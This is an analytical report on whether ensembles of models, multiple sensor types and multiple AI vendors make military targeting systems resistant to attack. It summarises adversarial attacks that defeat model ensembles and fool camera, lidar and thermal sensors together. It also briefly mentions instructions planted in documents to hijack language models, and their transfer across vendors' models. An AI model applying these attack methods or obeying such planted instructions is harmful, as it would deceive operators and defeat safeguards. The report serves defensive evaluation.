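Yang and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. They trained three models with each method and let attacks change each pixel's colour values by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack that fooled one DVERGE model fooled another only 3 to 6 percent of the time. With Pang's method, the rate was 60 to 70 percent. With Kariyappa and Qureshi's, more than 80 percent of attacks transferred between two of the three models.

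The table shows how often three models with averaged outputs classified pictures correctly. In the two surrogate columns, the attacker made 30 altered versions of each picture, and a picture counted as correct only if the models got all 30 right.

| Training method | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Surrogates trained the same way | Direct attack on all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
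| Pang | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Kariyappa and Qureshi | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | not tested | 48.2% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | not tested | 44.1% |

DVERGE gave real protection against an enemy who developed attacks on ordinary models. More than half of that protection disappeared when the enemy also used DVERGE to train the surrogate models, and nearly all of it disappeared when the enemy had the defended models themselves. Using eight models instead of three raised the figure for this last case only to 10.7 percent.

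Only 3 to 6 percent of attacks built to fool one of the three models transfer to the others, but an attacker who looks for patterns that fool all three can make them fail together 98 percent of the time. Low transfer between a vendor's models therefore doesn't show that they would resist an attack designed to fool them all.

Combining DVERGE with adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary pictures but reduced it under direct attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited capacity, since a model that learns more fragile features has less room for robust ones. The better choice depends partly on whether the enemy is likely to capture the models.

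Even after diversity training, some pairs of models can still share many weaknesses. When Yang and colleagues trained five models using larger alterations, 79 percent of attacks on the second model also fooled the fourth, although transfer between most pairs was lower than before. A buyer would need to check every pair, because an average could hide a pair with many shared weaknesses.

Competing vendors would also find DVERGE hard to use. They would have to exchange altered pictures throughout training, and anyone who stole those pictures would learn a lot about what fools each model.

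### Attacking all the models together

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences could be combined into a strong one. Its adaptive attacks defeated all three combinations tested.

Feature squeezing classifies the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. Its inventors reported 99.74 percent accuracy in telling altered pictures from normal ones, but that figure was for attacks not designed to evade the defence. Warren He and colleagues fooled the classifier on every picture they tried without setting off the alarm. On handwritten digits, this took changes only 23 percent larger than those needed to beat the reduced-colour copy alone.

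Another system had one network that knew all ten digits and many specialists that each knew only some. For every test picture, He and colleagues found an altered version that made all the relevant networks give the same wrong answer. The changes were 81 percent larger than for a single network, but still small. They also combined three detectors from separate research teams and raised an alarm if any one of them flagged a picture. An attacker then needed to make a change about 60 percent larger, but it was still too small for a person to notice.

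Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues later revised the specialist system in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020). If its networks disagree about a picture, their average confidence can't rise much above 50 percent, so the system can reject the picture. They reported that direct attacks succeeded much less often than against ordinary networks. But they analysed an attacker who follows the gradient of the averaged output, whereas He and colleagues had beaten the earlier version by penalising each relevant network's answer separately. The revised system should be tested against that attack too.

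Testing a defence against adaptive attacks is difficult, and designers often test their own defences with attacks that are too weak. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, three of which combined several models. Most had already been tested against some adaptive attack, but the team found much stronger attacks on all thirteen.

Pang's method was one of them. Its reported accuracy was 48 percent when each pixel value could change by up to about 2.5 out of 255. The original attacks had mostly stopped after ten steps, so Tramèr and colleagues first made the steps three times as large, which cut accuracy to 26 percent. Running 250 steps cut it to 10 percent, and repeating the attack from different starting points cut it to 7 percent. They then used an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, which reduced accuracy to zero after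 a few repetitions.

Another defence had each network answer a different yes-or-no question about the picture, then matched the pattern of answers to the nearest entry in a code table, which was meant to tolerate a few wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy from a reported 57 percent to under 5 percent. The remaining defence, EMPIR, took a majority vote of three models that stored their numbers with different precision. An attack on the average of the three models' outputs reduced its accuracy to 1.5 percent, even though an attacker needed to fool only two of them.

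A newer defence also failed. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a 2024 paper by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed combining predictions from several layers of one network, which receives each picture at several resolutions with added noise. The defence appeared to resist standard attacks without adversarial training. Within months, Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that the noise and the way of combining predictions had kept those attacks from finding useful gradients. Their own attack cut the defence's accuracy to below 5 percent on two standard sets of pictures. Because the defence used parts of one network, its failure is weaker evidence about models from separate developers.

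Some proposals rely on the attacker's ignorance or on using more models. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, reported promising results when the attacker knew nothing about how the defence combined its models. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three weak defences are unlikely to stop every kind of attack, but that many varied ones can cover each other's gaps. An attacker who has captured the whole system would know how its models are combined, and could search for an attack that works against all the defences.

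Adversarial training has a better record. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) lists it among the few defences that have kept any advantage under adaptive attack. A military with a limited budget might therefore do better to harden one model before paying for several undefended ones.

### Why the combined attack works

A voter turns several models into one larger model with a single input and a single output. An attacker who has all the parts can attack it like any other model, by looking for the altered picture x′, within his limit, that gives the highest total loss:

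Σ LCE(fₘ(x′), y)

It is hard for an attacker to search for inputs that fool a majority vote, because the vote's output jumps from one answer to another. The attacker can instead target the average of the models' probabilities, which changes smoothly, as in the attack on EMPIR.

A rough calculation shows how little protection even well-separated models can add. Suppose three models have gradients of equal length, all at right angles to each other. An attacker has to fool only two to defeat the majority, so he changes the picture in the direction halfway between those two models' gradients, 45 degrees from each. Each model's loss rises 71 percent as fast as it would if he attacked that model alone, so he needs a change about 1.4 times as large.

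Three gradients can all be at most 120 degrees apart. The direction halfway between two of them is then 60 degrees from each, and the attacker needs a change twice as large. This assumes that loss rises steadily as the picture changes, which is only approximately true for small changes. He and colleagues measured increases of 23 to 81 percent, also less than double, although their systems weren't simple votes of three.

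Doubling the required change is useful if the enemy has to keep the change invisible, but much less useful against paint on a truck.

### N-version machine learning

Reliability engineers have also built voting systems from trained models. In 2018, Wu and colleagues combined three networks that steer a car. Fumio Machida proposed N-version machine learning in 2019, which applies N-version programming to the models in safety-critical systems. Machida and Qiang Wen later studied systems that vary the inputs as well as the models.

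Voting doesn't always help, even when no one is attacking the models. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, compared all 364 possible trios of 14 image models with the best model in each trio. On ordinary pictures, most trios were less accurate than their best member when they decided by majority vote. Averaging the models' outputs worked better.

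*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, co-authored by Machida and Wen, tests a voting method that accounts for how dangerous each mistake would be. The system has three networks with different architectures, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same pictures of German traffic signs. Mistaking a 30 km/h limit for 80 km/h counts as a severe error and scores 10. Less dangerous errors score 1 or 0. A model's risk score is the sum, over every possible mistake, of the mistake's frequency multiplied by its severity. The voter weights each model's probabilities in inverse proportion to the model's risk score, then chooses the sign with the highest total.

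EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. If each model cast a single weighted vote, EfficientNetB0 would always win because its weight is more than half the total, so an enemy would have to defeat only that model. In the study's robustness tests, this simpler weighted vote gave exactly the same results as EfficientNetB0 on unaltered pictures. Adding weighted probabilities instead partly avoids this problem, since VGG16 and AlexNet can outweigh EfficientNetB0 when they give another answer a high probability and EfficientNetB0 gives its own answer a low one.

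The study altered the pictures with two standard attacks. The weaker attack makes a single change and barely affected any system. The table gives results for the stronger attack, which takes ten steps, with a limit of about 8. Each system classified about 6,300 pictures.

| System | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Severe errors, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 46.9% | 539 |
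| VGG16 | 97.3% | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 61.7% | 338 |
| Safety-weighted probabilities | 98.4% | 62.2% | 48 |

Safety weighting hardly improved accuracy over a majority vote, but it greatly reduced severe errors. The majority vote may have made so many severe errors because, at least in the study's ordinary tests, it used AlexNet's answer whenever all three models disagreed. A military could use similar weights to treat mistaking an ambulance for an armoured vehicle as a worse error than missing a truck.

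These attacks do not appear to have been adaptive. The study reports no attack on the combined output and doesn't specify which model's gradients produced the altered pictures. Its results also suggest that the attack was poorly suited to defeating the vote. Raising the limit from about 8 to about 13 cut each single model's accuracy by 4 to 6 points, but left the safety-weighted system at 62.2 percent. An attack built for that system should have become stronger with more room to change the picture. The study therefore shows that safety weighting limits the damage from attacks that aren't designed to beat it. An adaptive attack would probably do much more damage, and even this one made the system misread more than a third of the signs.

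### Choosing a model at random

A drone could also carry several models and run one chosen at random. Even if the enemy knows all the models, he has to paint his truck to fool them before he knows which one the next drone will use.

Suppose a pattern built for one model always fools it and has a probability t of fooling any other. If the defender chooses among n models with equal probability, the pattern succeeds with probability

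1/n + (1 − 1/n) × t

If t is 20 percent, the enemy succeeds every time against a single known model, 60 percent of the time against two, 47 percent against three and 28 percent against ten. The success rate never falls below t, however many models the defender adds, so random selection works best when attacks rarely transfer.

But the enemy can also design a pattern for the whole set. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard attack on systems with random parts, which averages the gradients over many draws. A pattern that fools each model 80 percent of the time will succeed 80 percent of the time, whatever odds the defender uses to pick a model, so picking at random adds no protection against it.

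If a pattern always defeats some of the models and never the others, random selection gives the enemy the same odds as a fleet divided evenly among the models, provided he can't predict which drone he will face next. With three models, random selection is therefore better than voting only if the pattern defeats exactly two of them.

Drawing a model at random again during the flight can help if a single detection is enough. Suppose a pattern always defeats models A and B but never C. A drone that draws once will miss the truck two thirds of the time. If it draws five times while the truck is in view, it will miss the truck only if it never draws C, which happens 13 percent of the time. But every model then has a chance to raise a false alarm, so this suits a drone that flags objects for an operator better than one that strikes without approval.

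Repeated attempts can favour the enemy too. If a military system picks one of three language models at random to read each document, and the enemy plants instructions that work on only one of them, each attempt has a one in three chance of success. Five attempts give him an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Random selection is more useful when he loses equipment, such as a truck, with each attempt.

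The choice of model also has to be unpredictable. If a force changes models every Monday, an enemy who learns the schedule can prepare the right pattern for each week. The force could choose one model before launch and load only that one, so that a captured drone doesn't expose the others, but the drone then couldn't switch models in flight.

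## Can one trick fool several kinds of sensor?

One object can fool two kinds of sensor at once. Researchers have done this to cameras paired with lidar and to cameras paired with thermal imagers, though mostly in simulation or at short range. Fooling two kinds of sensor is harder than fooling several models that receive the same picture, because the object has to meet a separate physical condition for each sensor. But many systems merge their sensors' data in a way that lets an attacker defeat the whole system by fooling only the camera.

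### Why a second sensor makes an attack harder

Paint can transform how a truck looks to a camera, but it barely changes the truck's heat, its shape as measured by lidar, or the radio waves it reflects to a radar. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that paint and stickers barely affect lidar data because they barely change an object's shape, and that the laser pulses earlier researchers had used against lidar had no proven effect on camera models.

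Attacks can transfer between two image models, but they are much less likely to transfer between a camera and a thermal imager. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* that patterns made for one sensor do not transfer effectively to the other.

An attacker can still use a separate trick for each sensor, but then has to develop and coordinate them all. The attacker can instead change something that all the sensors register. Shape is the obvious candidate because it affects a truck's outline in a picture, the distances that lidar measures and the radio waves that return to a radar.

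### Early and late fusion

In early fusion, one network receives the data from all the sensors, or features extracted from that data, and produces a single answer. In late fusion, each sensor has its own model, and a final step compares the models' answers. Some researchers add a middle category for networks that process each sensor's data separately before merging the features. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) counts these networks as early fusion because they merge the features before producing an answer.

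Early fusion can be more accurate, since the network can learn how a texture in the picture goes with a shape in the lidar data. The drawback is that bad data from one sensor mixes with good data from the other. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which each fused feature c is a weighted sum of camera features a and lidar features b:

cᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + Σ vᵢₖ bₖ

If an attack changes the first camera feature by Δ, the fused feature becomes

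c′ᵢ = cᵢ + wᵢ₁ Δ

This happens to every fused feature that gives a₁ any weight. The rest of the network then uses the altered features, even though the lidar data are correct.

Suppose a network detects a truck whenever a fused feature, the weighted sum of a camera feature and a lidar feature, is at least 2. The camera feature has a weight of 1 and the lidar feature a weight of 3. For a real truck, both features are 1, so the sum is 4. If paint pushes the camera feature down to −2, the sum falls to 1 and the network misses the truck, even though lidar has three times the weight. In late fusion, the same paint could only change the camera model's output to "no truck", and the lidar model would still detect the truck.

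Cheng and colleagues tested six camera–lidar detectors for self-driving cars with patterns that affected only the camera. This approach seemed unpromising because such detectors rely mainly on lidar. One of them, BEVFusion-PKU, scored 0.649 out of 1 for accuracy with lidar alone, 0.227 with cameras alone and 0.679 with both.

In recorded driving scenes, Cheng and colleagues digitally added a pattern one metre square to the back of a vehicle. Six detectors that combined camera and lidar data became much less confident that the vehicle was there. Their average confidence fell from 0.728 to 0.156, and anything below 0.3 counted as a miss. Confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095 for a detector that used only cameras, so the correct lidar data had helped the other six very little. A detector that used only lidar would barely have picked up a flat pattern. Adding cameras to BEVFusion-PKU had therefore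 raised its accuracy in ordinary conditions by 0.03 but made it vulnerable to this kind of pattern.

Another pattern was placed on the road to hide all the people and vehicles around it. It cut BEVFusion-PKU's accuracy in the test scene from 0.824 to 0.353 and seriously impaired one other detector, but hardly affected the remaining four. The two vulnerable detectors processed images with transformers, which can link distant parts of an image, while at least three of the resistant ones used convolutional networks. After Cheng and colleagues retrained one of the vulnerable detectors with a convolutional network, the image areas it was sensitive to were mostly on the objects themselves. The choice of image network can therefore greatly affect a detector's vulnerability even when the sensors stay the same.

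These attacks relied on full knowledge of the detector. In the physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three people near a printed pattern but combined the photographs with lidar data from an existing recording. A pattern half a metre square on a vehicle cut a detector's confidence by 79 percent from 5 metres away, but by only 4 percent from 15 metres. A drone starts looking for trucks from much farther away, so an enemy would probably have to cover most of a truck with the pattern.

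Late fusion prevents the mixing, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the result depends on how much weight the final step gives each sensor. Cheng and colleagues mention an earlier attack on lidar alone that succeeded against Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system with late fusion. They attribute its success to the greater weight that Apollo gave to lidar.

### One object against two sensors

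To be sure of defeating late fusion, an attacker has to make both models fail. Cao and colleagues tried this on four pairings of a camera model and a lidar model, taken from Apollo and from Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. They slightly altered the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, and digitally inserted each object into 100 recorded driving scenes. They counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the object, so a successful attack would defeat any rule for comparing the models' answers.

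The computed shape succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for random changes of about the same size. Toy cars designed for one combination of models fooled the others about 75 percent of the time. In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone every time.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (*Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, 2023) searched for patches that would hide a person from both a visible-light and an infrared detector. They needed only the detectors' confidence scores, not their internal workings. They rated each candidate patch by its effect on the detector it fooled less well. When they instead added its effects on the two detectors, the success rate fell from 73 to 51 percent, because a patch could score well by fooling one detector thoroughly and the other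 hardly at all.

Zhu and colleagues made clothing intended to hide a person from every angle. They tested it on visible–thermal detectors with early, middle and late fusion, and on a pair of independent detectors.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Experiment | Sensors | Simulation | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Camera and lidar | 91–100% | 85–90%, in miniature |
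| Wei and colleagues | Visible and infrared | 69–73% | 46.5–73.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Visible and thermal | 99.6% | 71.0% |

The physical tests had limits. Cao and colleagues had lost access to their lidar-equipped car, so they tested a cone less than a sixth of full size on a model road. The models it was designed to fool missed it at 18 of 20 positions. Another combination of models missed it at 17 of 20, but also missed an ordinary cone at four. In an earlier test with the real car and a full-size object, the lidar model missed the object in 107 of 108 frames, but that test had no camera. Wei and colleagues got their best result indoors, with a person facing the cameras from 4 metres away. The success rate fell to 57 percent outdoors and to 46.5 percent when the person stood at a 30-degree angle.

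The clothing experiment is the most worrying for a buyer who relies on late fusion, because Zhu and colleagues successfully attacked all four arrangements. Keeping the sensors' decisions separate protects against a trick that works on one sensor, but not against an object designed to fool both.

These experiments used people or small objects, and none hid a truck. Cao and colleagues avoided full-size cars because they would have been much harder to print and put in place. An army would have to change a truck's outline while keeping the truck usable, and the truck's heat would vary as the engine ran. The experiments show that different sensors can share a weakness, but they provide little evidence about whether an army could exploit one cheaply across hundreds of vehicles.

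Standard defences helped somewhat. Smoothing the input was the best defence that Cao and colleagues tried without retraining. It reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 66 percent, and the system still detected ordinary objects. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of Wei and colleagues' patches from 73 to 50 percent. Neither test used an attack adapted to the defence, which might succeed more often.

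An attack would also have to fool any third sensor, but that requirement might not stop it. Cao and colleagues expected radar to make their attack harder but still possible, because an object's shape also affects radar. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together.

### Checking the sensors against each other

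If the camera model detects an empty road and the lidar model detects a large solid object, one of them is wrong. A system can use such disagreements to detect a fault or an attack, although it then needs a rule for choosing which sensor to rely on. The check is most useful against attacks on a single sensor. When an object escapes both sensors, as the altered cone did, the two outputs match and the check raises no alarm.

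An attacker might also make both sensors detect the same nonexistent object. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated this by adding a false object to a camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. Khan inserted the false data directly and did not build the equipment that would produce it on a road. The simulation supports the claim that agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an object is real, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could keep the two false signals aligned as a vehicle moves.

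Fusion also depends on the system correctly matching a warm area in the infrared image to a vehicle in the visible one. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack that disrupts this matching by camouflaging the object in the visible image and shifting its apparent position in the infrared one. A check for heat sources with no visible counterpart might catch the attack, but it would also flag ordinary misalignment between the two cameras.

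The newest evidence comes from *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five systems that combine camera and radar data. Two of the systems detect objects and three estimate distances. The researchers disturbed one sensor at a time, in eight ways for cameras, such as blur and lens distortion, and three for radar. Moderate camera disturbances were enough to cause severe errors, while the radar disturbances had much smaller effects.

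Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' heavy reliance on camera data and to the way they filter radar data, so the result doesn't show that radar made the systems robust. Bad radar data can't do much harm to a network that makes little use of its radar, but for the same reason the radar can't do much to correct a bad camera image. A buyer could test for this by degrading each sensor in turn. If the results hardly change when the radar fails, the radar is adding little protection, even though it works on a different physical principle from the camera.

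Zhou and colleagues recommend that designers estimate each sensor's reliability, check the sensors against each other and let a system continue safely when one sensor is badly degraded. There is not much evidence yet on how well such defences work. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists one method with a mathematical guarantee, MMCert, but its developers tested it on video clips and pictures of food.

### Decoys that imitate more than a shape

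A decoy could fool three excellent models from three vendors without exploiting a flaw in any of them, because it gives off signals like those of a real target. Adding a different kind of sensor can help because the decoy then has to imitate another physical property. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) lists what a good decoy must reproduce: the weapon's appearance, electromagnetic and radar signatures, heat and sound.

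Russia has used decoys that target two kinds of sensor. *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine* (Gluck, 2022) summarises a New York Times report in which US intelligence officials described small devices that Iskander-M ballistic missiles release in flight. The devices emit radio signals to mislead radar and give off heat to attract interceptors.

Some ground decoys also combine two signals. Forces News describes inflatable vehicles with a built-in heat source. It is harder to confirm that anyone in Ukraine uses decoys that convincingly imitate shape, heat and radar return together. Kyiv Post reports that inflatable decoys from the Czech company Inflatech imitate all three well enough to fool a sophisticated enemy, but that claim is not a test result. In March 2024, Euromaidan Press found no official confirmation that Ukraine was using any Western-made decoys. According to UNITED24 Media,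 engineers are still exploring components that would emit false radio or radar signals.

Much simpler decoys have worked against an enemy who apparently checked only one kind of sensor. In 2022, Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, and Russian drones filmed them. Army Recognition, citing the Washington Post, reports that the copies drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles in a few weeks. The figure comes from a senior Ukrainian official, who had an interest in calling the decoys a success. Unheated wood would probably have looked wrong on a thermal imager. Some decoys fail even on camera. Business Insider reports that a Ukrainian brigade recognised an inflatable Russian T-72 tank as a fake.

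Decoys are cheap compared with the missiles they attract. Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M* quotes Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, who put the price of a decoy at $10,000 to $25,000, an Iskander at up to $4 million and a Kinzhal missile at about $12 million. Even at the highest decoy price, $4 million would buy 160 decoys. But these decoys cost more than an attack drone such as the Hornet, which costs $6,000. Using one to attract such a drone is worthwhile only if it saves a real vehicle or wastes several drones.

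Adding another sensor doesn't help if the real target and the fake are the same in everything it measures. *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was then sending against Ukraine. Neither radar nor sharpshooters could tell which drones carried explosives, because the decoys are real flying drones and the lack of a warhead can't be seen from outside. Some decoys also contain lenses that strengthen their radar return and make them look like larger threats, according to a Ukrainian analyst quoted by CEPA.

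### Confirming a nuclear attack

Nuclear early warning is the main operational precedent for confirming a danger with two kinds of sensor. A US Senate document published by GovInfo describes how, in the American system of 1980, satellites first detected the infrared radiation from a missile's burning engine, and ground-based radars then tracked the missile itself. The document calls this "dual phenomenology". War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes modern practice as also using two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared sensors and sensors for nuclear detonations. This is in effect late fusion, with people comparing the reports.

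On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, showed 2,200 Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) explains that software simulating a Soviet attack had got into the live warning system. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute away from calling the president to recommend retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false.

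Neither kind of sensor had failed. The false data entered the system at the command's headquarters, after the point where the sensors' reports arrived, so having two kinds of sensor could not prevent the alarm. According to an account published by the National Security Archive, having both did help people recognise the mistake, because satellite and radar reports showed no attack. By then, crews had already begun preparing the bombers.

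The US system produced three more false alarms in May and June 1980, which UPI (2019) attributes to a failed computer chip and badly designed messages. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes one in which the displays showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts saw different numbers. Officers again checked the raw sensor data and found no launches. The chip, like the simulation software, was in a part of the system that passed on warnings, so its failure affected the displays whatever the sensors detected.

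On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who had to decide whether to believe the report, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radars showed no attack.

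The false alarm Petrov faced is the clearest example of a second physical principle helping, since sunlit clouds don't produce radar returns like a missile's. But the radars could detect missiles only after they had risen above the horizon, so they would also have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. Petrov also doubted the alarm because his briefings had led him to expect a massive American attack, and the screens showed only five missiles.

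In all three years, people could look at separate sensor reports before anyone launched a weapon. A drone with early fusion may give its operator only one combined answer, with no separate radar or thermal reading to check it against. A drone that attacks without operator approval allows even less opportunity for such a check, unless its designers have built one in.

These alarms were accidents. There was no reason to expect the reflection that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm to produce a matching radar track. An enemy can deliberately produce heat and a radar return together, as the Iskander decoys do. An intruder could also bypass the sensors by inserting false data into the computers that combine their reports, the same stage where the errors of 1979 and 1980 arose. More kinds of sensor would not stop that attack, but people could discover it if they had a separate way to see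 the original data.

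## Does buying from several AI vendors give independent models?

Buying from several AI vendors protects a military against losing one of them, but it doesn't guarantee that their models will fail independently. Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. In one test, most of the planted instructions that worked on the strongest model also worked on the others. The US military relied on a single company's model for classified work until 2026 and has since brought in several more. Its officials have given sensible reasons for the change but have said little about exploits.

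### From one model to several

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CDAO (2025) said the awards would speed up the military's adoption of AI and broaden its experience with the most advanced models.

Although four AI companies had contracts, Anthropic was still the only company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems in March 2026, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Anthropic's model, Claude, was part of Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises intelligence and helps staff choose targets.

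By then Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days.

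On 1 May, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements to put AI from other companies on its classified networks. It first named SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined them later that day (Breaking Defense 2026), so some accounts mention seven companies and others eight.

On 31 August, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used the platform by May.

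Moving classified work off Claude took longer. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of it had moved, and that the Maven work had done so months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as expecting to finish by the end of September. On 5 October, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a repost of a BBC report, cites several people who said the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Some of them described Claude as embedded in Maven, which seems to conflict with Michael's account unless they were describing an earlier arrangement.

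Anthropic's exclusion may not be permanent. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a federal judge in California sided with the company in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one in September. According to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably grant the request.

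### What several vendors are for

Buying from several vendors could keep a military supplied with AI if one vendor withdraws or the government bars it, give the military more power to bargain over terms, and make its AI more resistant to exploits. A policy can deliver one of these benefits without the others.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic tested whether having several vendors protects supply. The Pentagon had contracts with three other AI companies when it barred Anthropic, but it still took seven months to stop using Claude. Some of the delay came from users who preferred Claude, and some from the work of replacing it. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of one contractor said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. According to one official, staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some of the work Claude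 had done. A second vendor therefore keeps the work going only if its model is already approved, connected and familiar to the people who need it.

Vendors may also withdraw together, because if one company objects to something the military wants to do with AI, others may object too. Almost any second supplier would protect a military if the first went bankrupt, but it would need one with different views if the first refused the work. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts how Google left Project Maven, the forerunner of today's platform, in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over its contract.

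Discussions of the new policy often mention bargaining power. In its May announcement, the War Department promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", and a Reuters report carried by CNA said this probably referred to the department's dependence on Anthropic. Roslyn Layton argued in a Federal News Network commentary that being able to swap vendors gives the Pentagon negotiating power it has rarely had in decades. Toh and Mullins note that the newer agreements appear to give the military more control over how it uses the models.

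In September, Michael gave a further reason, saying that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. He added that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. This is a good argument for being able to switch models, but it would hold even if every model had the same weaknesses.

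Officials mentioned exploits once, in the March memo ordering the removal of Anthropic's products. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, warned that adversaries "can exploit vulnerabilities" in the Pentagon's daily operations, but she gave this as a reason to remove one vendor. In the May and August announcements, officials didn't discuss whether a single exploit could defeat several of the new models. Because they didn't promise protection against this, it would be unfair to criticise the policy for not providing it, but it would also be a mistake to assume that it does.

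### Eight companies, fewer models

The eight companies named in May fill several different roles. Layton expects OpenAI and Google to provide leading models, Reflection to provide models whose internal numbers the government can inspect, Nvidia to provide computing hardware, SpaceX to provide communications, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon to deploy AI on a large scale. The division isn't strict, since Amazon also makes models. But many of the companies supply different layers of one system, and a system that needs all its layers is at most as safe as the weakest one. If the model, the cloud and the communications link each have an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent.

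GenAI.mil is closer to real design diversity, because Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok can do many of the same office tasks. As in a mixed fleet, an exploit that works only on Gemini would not affect work done with ChatGPT or Grok.

Some attacks, though, need only one vulnerable model. An enemy who wants to steal a plan that staff have shared with all three models has to defeat only the weakest. The motor controller with different encryption on each channel had the same weakness. Adding a vendor whose model is easy to fool could therefore make leaks more likely.

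### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. They used hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

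The last two rows of the table show how much higher this rate was for models from the same company and for pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 42% | 60% |
| Increase if both come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
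| Increase if both are more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

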